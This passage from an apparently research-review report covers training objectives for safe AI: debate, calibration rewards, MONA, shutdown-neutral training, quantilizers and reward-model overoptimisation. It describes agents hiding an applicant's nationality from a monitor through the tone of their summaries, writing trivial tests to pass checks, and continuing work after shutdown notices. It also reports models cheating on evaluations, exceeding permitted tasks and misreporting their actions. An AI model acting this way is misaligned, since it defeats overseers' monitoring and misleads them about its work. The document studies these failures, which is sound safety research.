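None of these theorems shows that training makes a system good at debate. Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, treats that as a separate claim in an argument that an AI research agent is safe to use. The argument also relies on the claims that good debaters are mostly honest, that they stay honest in use, and that the setting can tolerate some errors. Honest debaters may also pursue other aims. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules honestly and still put information in the transcript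 that it shouldn't disclose.

The UK AI Security Institute asks in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of its research agenda, whether other models of bounded rationality would lead to different equilibria in debate. Current theory mostly assumes that a limited debater makes the best use of limited computing power. The language models that underbid in second-price auctions don't fit that description, because honest bidding would have taken no calculation.

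## Experiments that train AI systems on objectives meant to reward safe conduct

In a few experiments, researchers have worked out what an exact optimiser of some objective would do and then trained a system on that objective. The trained system can fall short of the prediction because training didn't find the best-scoring behaviour, because the objective rewarded the wrong thing, or because what the system learned on one set of tasks didn't carry over to another. In some experiments, researchers can tell which of these happened.

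### Language models that state their confidence

Developers often train language models to reason by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q with each answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty from the reward:

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. For an answer with a probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p² − (p − q)². The second term disappears if the model states its real chance of being right, and the first is largest for the answer most likely to be right. An exact optimiser therefore gives its best answer with an honest confidence.

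The logarithmic score, which is better at penalising understated risks, doesn't work here. A model that is 50% sure of its best answer would expect a reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would do better to give an answer it knows to be wrong and state a confidence of zero, which earns 0. The Brier score has the same problem if the designer leaves out the reward for being correct.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They deleted some of the necessary paragraphs, which made many questions hard or impossible to answer with certainty. The table gives the calibration error, which is calculated by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between each group's confidence and the share of its answers that were right. An exact optimiser would have a calibration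 error of about zero.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained on correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a second model to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Trained with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

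A model that was right 63% of the time and always reported complete certainty would have the same error of 0.37. The Brier penalty removed nearly all of this error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the prompt, since prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error only to 0.34.

However, a low calibration error is not hard to achieve. A model that always gave 62% as its confidence would also have a calibration error near zero, with an average Brier penalty of about 0.235. The trained model's penalty was 0.21, so its confidence helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but only a little. Nobody knows the true chance of success for each question, so it is unclear how much better an exact optimiser would have done.

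On mathematics problems, one training run did earn less reward than it could have. Training with the Brier penalty gave an accuracy of 72.7% and an average penalty of 0.17, for a reward of about 0.56. When Damani and colleagues first trained the model on 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty and then on the same reward, accuracy was 72.2% and the penalty 0.14, for a reward of about 0.58. The original run had therefore missed at least 0.02 or so of the available reward, and the cause must have been weak optimisation, because the objective was the same. A shortfall of 0.025 is enough for the stated confidence to be wrong by 16 percentage points on every answer. The worked examples also lowered accuracy on other subjects, from 51% to 44%.

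Calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21 on the six tests that were not used in the HotpotQA training. This is a failure of generalisation, since the same reward would have penalised those errors if the questions had been in the training set. The model also tended to place too much total confidence on contradictory answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and also uses a model's stated confidence in its reasoning.

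### Training each step on its own reward

The confidence experiments had an answer key. In longer tasks, an agent may find a way to score well that its designers would not want. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the designers may not notice it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent hacks that take several steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each step credit for all the reward that follows it, so an agent can learn to take early steps that set up a reward hack later. MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) trains each step only on its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues use the same incentive diagrams as Everitt and colleagues to prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards, though it still has an incentive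 to impress the overseer at the current step.

In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed invented loan applications. It first had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. It then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. An agent that leaves out nationality can therefore be right about 70% of the time, and a higher score is a sign that it is still conveying nationality in the rewritten text.

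The ordinary agent scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and it did so without alerting the monitor. It had learned to describe the same finances more harshly for some nationalities and then base its decision on that tone. Changing only the nationality on an application sharply reduced its performance. The MONA agent scored roughly the best possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference. This pattern held in all five training runs of each method.

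In a second experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. The ordinary agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured score was high but its code was bad. The MONA agent had a lower measured score, but its code did better on separate, thorough tests. Both agents tried writing trivial tests during training, so MONA didn't avoid this hack merely by failing to discover it. The researchers had prompted the model to start as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, which may have affected what it tried.

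A computer can solve a small box-pushing game exactly, which removes optimisation error. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the game once it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score twice. Under the exact solutions, an agent that looks far enough ahead blocks the camera, while a one-step agent with good approval pushes in one box. Neither agent makes mistakes, so the difference must come from the objective. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the published contrast in agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

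The known failures of MONA also come from the objective. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what a fixed copy of the model later decided about the loan, the agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. Each reward still covered only one step, but it now depended on the later decision. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming task, for example, the agent could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected output.

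An overseer can approve only plans it understands, so the method also rules out good plans that no human would have thought of. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

### Agents trained to be neutral about shutdown

Earlier proposals for safe shutdown tried to make an agent exactly indifferent between shutting down and continuing, and small errors could make them fail. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, instead proposes that the agent should have preferences only between courses of action that last equally long before shutdown. If it can choose between lengths, it should pick one at random and then do as well as it can within that length. Thornley proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent never gives up anything it values to change the probabilities of being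 shut down at different times.

To train this behaviour, researchers give the agent the same choice many times. Its reward is the share it earns of the score available at the length it chose, multiplied by a discount. Each time the agent repeats a length, later rewards for that length fall by a fixed factor relative to the others. With two lengths, the exact optimum is to choose each length half the time and always take the best option at the length chosen.

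*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced this reward and tested it on simple agents that collected coins on a grid. *Towards Shutdownable Agents Generalizing Stochastic Choice*, updated in October 2026, extended it to neural networks and to four language models. Each language model read about a task, such as analysing a dataset, and chose between options such as shutting down after 50,000 steps with work scoring 5 or 3, or after 100,000 steps with work scoring 9 or 7. The target was to choose at random between the options scoring 5 and 9.

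The table covers 500 prompts about kinds of task that did not appear in training. Randomness is the entropy of the chosen lengths. It is 0 if the model always picks the same length and 1 if it picks each length equally often. The default models had the same training but with an ordinary reward.

| Model | Randomness, default | Randomness, neutral training | Share of available score, neutral training |
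|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 99.5% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 99.8% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 99.3% |

The researchers estimated randomness from eight answers per prompt, and eight tosses of a fair coin often don't split evenly. A perfectly random model would therefore average only about 0.90 on this test, so gpt-oss-20b was already close to the optimum, while Granite was well short of it.

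An earlier version of these results was partly wrong because the order of the options had affected the models' choices. The researchers reran the experiments with larger models, shuffled options and reasoning before each answer. A model may look random about shutdown when it only prefers whichever option is listed first. A model that always picked the earlier of the two best options would score about 0.5 on the new test. All four models scored higher, so order alone can't explain their results.

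Safety depends on whether a model will accept lower scores to influence its shutdown, and the training never included that choice. In a typical test prompt, the model had a 65% chance of an early shutdown with work scoring 3 and a 35% chance of a late one with work scoring 9. It could put effort into a script that cut the chance of early shutdown to 25%, but its work would then score 1 if shutdown came early and 7 if it came late. The script raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5. A neutral agent refuses it, because the work is worse at either shutdown time.

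Neutral training lowered the share of answers in which the models paid by 5 to 20 percentage points compared with the default models, and by 17 to 27 points when the benefit of paying was small. In theory, a neutral agent never pays, whatever the benefit. The trained models probably still paid partly because they generalised imperfectly from their training, which used choices between guaranteed outcomes, to the test, which used gambles. But they also didn't choose perfectly at random on the kind of choice they were trained on, and they may violate the other conditions that Thornley's proof needs. The experiment can't separate these causes, but training some models directly on gambles would help.

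Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that technical solutions to the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance. The share of available score in the table doesn't show such a loss, because it is relative to the chosen length. In the dataset example, a default model always takes the 9, while a neutral one averages 7 and still counts as fully useful. The researchers accept that their measure isn't the intuitive one, but argue that rewarding the total score would teach agents to prefer later shutdown. They hope that in real use, where agents can't simply choose a length, neutrality would mostly make agents forgo gains like the 0.4 points in the gamble.

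Thorstad also doubts that the problem is severe enough to justify the drawbacks. He cites an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which three of thirteen models kept working on maths problems in 88% to 95% of trials after being told that they were about to be shut down. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% or less in two of the three, but only to 72% in the third, Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by also telling them how to comply. The tasks were harmless, so the results are weak evidence about dangerous ones, but they suggest that tests of neutral training should include a clear instruction as a baseline.

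### A solver and an auditor

In the experiments described so far, the researchers fixed the reward in advance. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains two models against each other and changes the rewards during training. One model, the solver, answers a question, and the other, the auditor, decides whether to check the answer.

Suppose the solver gains g from a persuasive wrong answer, whether or not the auditor checks it, and loses d if an audit exposes it. The auditor earns r for exposing a wrong answer, pays a for each audit, and pays a further f if it accuses a correct answer. In equilibrium,

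share of honest answers = (r − a)/(r + f), and share of answers audited = g/d.

With an auditor's reward of r = 1, a = 0.1 and f = 0.5, 60% of answers are honest. With g = 0.2 and a penalty of d = 1, the auditor checks 20% of answers. Doubling d halves the audit rate to 10%, because a smaller chance of being caught is now enough to deter the solver, but leaves honesty at 60%. Raising r to 4 increases honesty to 87%.

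Learning agents generally don't settle at this equilibrium. If the solver becomes more honest, auditing no longer increases the auditor's reward, so the auditor stops checking, and wrong answers then increase the solver's reward again. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a controller that repeatedly chooses among eight sets of rewards, trains both models on the chosen set for a while, and favours the sets that have led to good results by the designers' own values.

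In the main experiment, the solver and the auditor were both versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test meant to make the program fail. The table gives the share of all problems on which the solver submitted a wrong program, which the paper calls the hallucination rate.

| Training | Validation problems | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
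| Before training | 61.9% | 85.3% |
| Solver alone | 62.2% | – |
| Both models, fixed reward for correctness | 60.8% | 84.0% |
| Both models, fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% | – |
| Both models, changing rewards | 28.6% | 56.8% |

Wrong programs fell by 52% compared with the best baseline on the validation problems, which resembled the training problems. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming-contest problems, they fell by 32% compared with the fixed reward for correctness. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be luck.

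The solver mostly learned when to decline, not how to write better programs. When Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer every LiveCodeBench problem, it failed 85% of them, about the same as before training. It failed 99% of the problems it would have declined, so it had chosen well which ones to decline. It was also more selective than a solver trained alone with a reward for declining, which learned to decline almost everything.

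Scored by the designers' own values, however, the trained pair did worse on LiveCodeBench than the untrained models. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to a change in difficulty, which would make it a failure of generalisation. The objective may also be responsible. It assigns 0.1 to declining, 0.5 to a wrong program that the auditor catches and −1 to one that it misses, so submitting a wrong program is worth more on average than declining if the auditor catches more than 73% of them. On problems where most programs are wrong, an auditor can reach that rate by flagging every program as wrong, and a solver that cautiously declines then loses points.

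The run with fixed detailed rewards failed when the auditor almost stopped objecting, declining to do so 99.7% of the time partway through training. This fits the theory, and Agarwal and colleagues explain that auditing was no longer worthwhile as correct programs became common. Yet about 60% of the solver's validation attempts were still wrong at the end, so a skilled auditor would have had many errors to catch. The auditor may have stopped because it was bad at writing tests that expose bugs, which would be a failure of optimisation rather than a rational response to the rewards. The equilibrium formula can't distinguish between these explanations because it assumes that auditing a wrong answer always exposes it.

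Programs are unusually easy to check. For other questions, Agarwal and colleagues suggest that a debate between AI systems could decide whether an answer is right. They calculate that if the judge is unreliable, the audit's deterrent effect is proportional to the difference between the judge's chance of rejecting a wrong answer and its chance of rejecting a right one. A judge that rejects 80% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones deters only half as well as a perfect one, so the auditor has to use it twice as often.

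In a 2024 debate experiment, Khan and colleagues found that debates between more persuasive language models led to more truthful answers. This fits the theory of debate, which assumes strong players. But a judge's accuracy alone doesn't measure how close the debaters are to their best strategies. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time, the honest debater may have missed a winning argument, or the judge may have been unable to recognise one. Telling these explanations apart would require a stronger search for winning arguments, like the searches for profitable lies in learned auctions.

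### Whether reward becomes the goal

All these predictions describe a system that maximises its reward. If Turner is right that reward only strengthens whatever behaviour led to it, theorems about reward-maximisers may not apply to a trained model.

The usual reply is that the theorems don't assume the model wants reward. Agarwal and colleagues call a behaviour "incentivised" only if training makes it more likely, and the work on neutral shutdown defines preferences by what an agent chooses. On this reading, training pushes behaviour towards the optimum, whatever goes on inside the model. The HotpotQA results support the reply, since a model with no evident desire for a good Brier score ended up close to calibrated. So does the loan agent, which found a way to cheat that nobody had shown it.

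However, an accident in the loan experiment is evidence against using the optimum to predict what a trained agent will do. In one run, the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so the ordinary agent would have earned more reward by stating the applicant's nationality openly. It continued to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries. Farquhar and colleagues think this is because the model already tended not to mention nationality, so training had few open mentions to reward. The agent ended up with a habit that earned less than the optimum, as one would expect from Turner's account. But a real reward-seeker might have done the same if it had never discovered that openness earned more reward.

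The reply is weakest outside training. One model might learn to estimate its chance of being right, while another learns to state about 60% whenever a paragraph seems to be missing. Both could do equally well on HotpotQA, so training would not favour either, but only the first would stay calibrated on a maths test. MONA has a similar limit. Its theorem shows that the method removes training's incentive to pursue hacks, but Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model may still pursue them because of a "character" its developers have given it.

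Tests like the shutdown gambles are more direct evidence on this, because they offer a choice that training never rewarded either way. Learning only to vary its picks from a list would not obviously make a model turn down the script more often. All four models turned it down more often than their default versions did, though in one case by only 5 percentage points. The training therefore taught them something more general than varying their picks, but its effect was far from reliable.

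## Evidence on flawed objectives and weaker optimisation

So far in this report, falling short of the optimum has mostly been a drawback, because the exact optimum was what the designer wanted. But if the specified objective is flawed, the exact optimum can be a bad outcome, and a system that falls short of it may do better, depending on how it falls short.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt, and the reward mixes each answer's true quality with an irrelevant feature that is strongest in the third answer.

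| Answer | How often the original model gives it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward looks useful at first because it ranks the first answer above the second, and the third is rare. Average quality is 0.74 without optimisation but drops to 0.4 with an exact optimiser, which always gives the third answer.

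### Sampling from the best fraction

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It needs a base distribution that the designer trusts, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely each one is. The quantilizer ranks these actions by expected score, keeps the best fraction q, and picks one of them at random according to the base probabilities.

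With q at 50%, a quantilizer in the example keeps all of the third answer's 2% and 48 of the first answer's 49 percentage points. It then gives the first answer 96% of the time and the third 4%, for an average quality of 0.88, which is better than either the original model or the exact optimiser. With q at 2%, it keeps only the third answer and does as badly as the exact optimiser.

Taylor's guarantee limits the harm that the score leaves out. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of q, so it divides their probabilities by q to make them add up to 1. It gives every other action a probability of zero, and the action at the cutoff may be only partly included. For every action, therefore,

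Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a causes, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution.

The proof doesn't use the score, so the limit holds however flawed the score is. With q at 0.01, the quantilizer causes at most 100 times the expected harm of the base distribution. If a person would cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer would cause one at most once in 10,000. The guarantee is useless if a person would cause a disaster once in 100 decisions, because the limit is then 100%.

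According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), quantilization is also the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way. A method that gave some action a probability above D(a)/q would break the limit if that action were the only harmful one. A designer can therefore do no better than give the highest-scoring actions their maximum probability, as a quantilizer does.

### What the base distribution must satisfy

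The base distribution's expected harm must be small enough to remain acceptable when multiplied by 1/q, and gains don't offset losses in calculating it. Suppose a trader gains $1m on half of their ordinary decisions and loses $1m on the other half, for reasons the score doesn't measure. The trader breaks even on average, but the expected harm is $500,000 per decision. If the losing decisions happen to score higher, a quantilizer could lose $1m every time. MIRI lists this as a known weakness.

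Repeated decisions can also weaken quantilization's limit on expected harm. An agent that quantilizes three decisions separately, with q at 0.01, can make a particular sequence of actions a million times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Expected harm is still limited to 100 times that of the base distribution if harms add up across decisions, but not if they come from a combination of actions, such as three individually harmless edits to a program that together delete a database. Quantilizing whole plans would restore the limit, but the agent would be much less selective about each decision.

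*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking at random from a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten, and asks where a trusted distribution would come from. Records of human decisions don't cover tasks that no person has done. A developer could train a model to imitate people, but the model would only approximate them.

A quantilizer can lose most of its guarantee when it is approximated. Suppose the exact quantilizer would cause a disaster once in 10,000 decisions, and training produces a system that behaves differently from it 1% of the time. Nothing limits the harm in that 1%, so the chance of disaster could be as high as 1.01%. The guarantee holds only if the trained system is accurate about actions too rare to appear in its training data.

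### Being near the maximum is different

An approximate optimiser that only has to score within ε of the maximum has no such guarantee. In the three-answer example, always giving the third answer is near-optimal for every ε, because that answer has the highest reward. Every other answer earns at least 0.02 less, so an agent within 0.002 of the maximum must give the third answer, which is the bad one, at least 90% of the time. This is the earlier margin bound with the good and bad actions exchanged. A larger ε allows better answers but doesn't require them.

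Carey (2019) proves a more general version of the contrast in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*. If the score can overstate an action's value by any amount, then there is no limit on the losses of a strategy that sometimes takes actions to which the base distribution assigns zero probability. A near-optimal agent can take such actions.

A quantilizer's safety therefore comes from its base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli's theorem on power-seeking showed that choosing less than the best option isn't enough by itself to make an agent safe.

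Carey also shows that the best response to a flawed score depends on how the score can err. Quantilizing gives the best guarantee when the score may overstate performance without limit but understate it only by a limited amount. When the overstatement is limited and the understatement isn't, either plain imitation or full optimisation gives a better guarantee. When neither is limited, only imitation gives any guarantee.

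Carey then tested the idea in three simple games, using systems trained to imitate only the demonstrations that scored best on a flawed reward. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the reward measured how far it leaned. A system trained to maximise this reward leaned over and fell. In all three games, the quantilizers outperformed the full optimisers on the true objective. One quantilizer, with q at 0.01, also did much better than a system that imitated every demonstration, but only in the hopping game. In the other two games, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that system.

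The theoretical guarantee applied to only one of those other two games, a pinball game, so the theory didn't predict where the method would work. Carey notes that the trained systems only approximated a quantilizer and learned from a limited number of demonstrations.

The method also reduces performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, suggests that a general limit on optimisation is unlikely to be worth the lost performance, because it restricts an agent's planning on every task. The plan is more favourable to limiting the time horizon over which training optimises, as MONA does.

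### How true quality changes as a proxy is pushed

Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then optimise the language model against it. The reward model is a proxy for what people want. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as this optimisation continues.

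A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, because asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

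They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the original model. This is the average, over the optimised model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall. By these formulas, the whole improvement is gone at four times the peak's divergence under best-of-n, and at about seven times under reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

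The proxy must have made errors that favoured the kinds of answers that strong optimisation finds. Random noise can't explain the fall, because if the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would keep rising with it, only more slowly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which overrates every answer by the same amount does no damage, because it still ranks them correctly.

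*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

How much optimisation a proxy can support depends on the data behind it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit for a simple model in which the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true quality is at most

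σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data give no reason to prefer any answer outside that set. Allowing a divergence much larger than ln(pM) can't raise this limit, and it risks over-optimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of data, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each amount, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached. These peaks rose roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. That growth is very slow, since increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, a formula using ln M fitted almost equally well. A developer could not count on reaching these peaks, because finding them required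 the gold scores.

### Recent measurements with rubrics

Many developers now have a language model grade answers against a written list of criteria, called a rubric. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) used such grades to train models on medical and scientific questions. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on separate benchmarks, where the cheap judge used in training and a stronger model that cost 20 times as much graded the same answers.

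For the largest model on the medical benchmark, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240, then fell to about 28% by step 600. The training judge's score rose to 72% over the same period. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for all three model sizes.

| Model size (parameters) | Medical, peak | Medical, average of steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, average of steps 400–600 |
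|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |

The highest of 30 noisy measurements slightly overstates the true peak, but this can't explain falls of 16 points or more in science. A judge that is always too strict by the same amount can't explain them either, because it would lower every score equally. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger judge could still distort the result if its errors changed with the model's style.

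Stopping the medical run at step 240 would have avoided the decline, but the training judge's score did not show that the peak had passed. Yang and colleagues removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no criterion was a constant target. The largest model's science score then fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak, rather than 21.5. Removing criteria hardly changed its score on the training rubrics, so the smaller decline wasn't simply the result of less training.

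A stronger judge helps with only part of the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes answers that the judge wrongly credits from answers that satisfy an incomplete rubric. Stronger judges wrongly credited far fewer answers. But judges using the rubric still preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original.

Updating the proxy during training doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), each update realigned a proxy that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores, but the language model over-optimised against it again within 200 steps every time. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was considerably more robust.

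### When staying close to the original model fails

A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty, β times the KL divergence, from the reward. *GARDO* (2025), which studies image generators, sets out what the exact optimum of this combined objective looks like. For two outputs x and y with proxy rewards r(x) and r(y),

P(x)/P(y) = [D(x)/D(y)] × e^((r(x) − r(y))/β),

where D is the original model and P the optimised one. If the original model was equally likely to produce both, the proxy alone decides between them. The penalty discourages unusual outputs, but it can't correct the proxy's ranking of ordinary ones.

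Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. It didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, although they caution that this may depend on their training settings.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45, its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%, while the proxy reward rose and the measured divergence stayed below 0.01. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger test had fallen by 43 percentage points, and the answers contained more citations and legal jargon. The small divergence may be partly an artefact of averaging. Training software often reports the average per token (a word or part of a word), and 0.007 per token would add up to 3.5 over a 500-token answer.

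Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the safeguard can fail completely if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the chance that the proxy overrates an answer by more than t is 1/t², so that an error above one million has a one in a trillion chance. A model that gives such answers once in 100,000 times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the original model is below 0.0002, and its answers are no better than before.

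The divergence is small because it averages over all answers, and 99,999 in 100,000 are unchanged. Yet the overrated answers have become ten million times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make them at most 100 times as likely, even though its KL divergence can be as high as ln 100, or 4.6. Best-of-n has a similar limit, because the chance that n samples include a given answer is at most n times the chance that one sample is that answer. A low KL divergence alone doesn't limit the harm from rare outputs in this way.

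Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, true quality grows without limit as the penalty is relaxed, provided that possible quality has no upper limit. They tested two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for inputs with extreme scores found none that would raise the average reward while keeping the penalty small. But they consider independence unlikely in practice, and they don't claim that training would find the worst policies.

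A proxy with a maximum score rules out this failure but not ordinary over-optimisation. Yang and colleagues' rubric scores can't exceed 100%, and quality still fell.

### Frontier systems in 2026

In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reported on its attempt to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated.

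| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement and says that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

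Three months later, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and, in some tests, didn't accurately disclose its actions. It had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that OpenAI models had already breached the developer platform Hugging Face in July.

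The records can't show whether these are cases of over-optimisation, in which models are trained so hard to finish tasks that they cheat or exceed their authority. To work out how close a system was to the optimum, an outsider would need to know its training objective, its score on that objective and the highest possible score. OpenAI hasn't published these for either model.

If GPT-6.1 Astra's training rewarded finished tasks and ignored permission, going ahead without asking could have been close to optimal. If training heavily penalised unauthorised actions, the same behaviour would have been far from optimal. It could also have been a failure to generalise, if the model reliably asked for permission in training but not in the later tests. METR's score doesn't show how close the model came to optimal behaviour either, because it measures success on METR's tasks and not on whatever OpenAI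 rewarded.

OpenAI could rule out some of these explanations with its own records. But even a developer who knows the objective usually knows only the best score any training run has reached, not the highest possible score.
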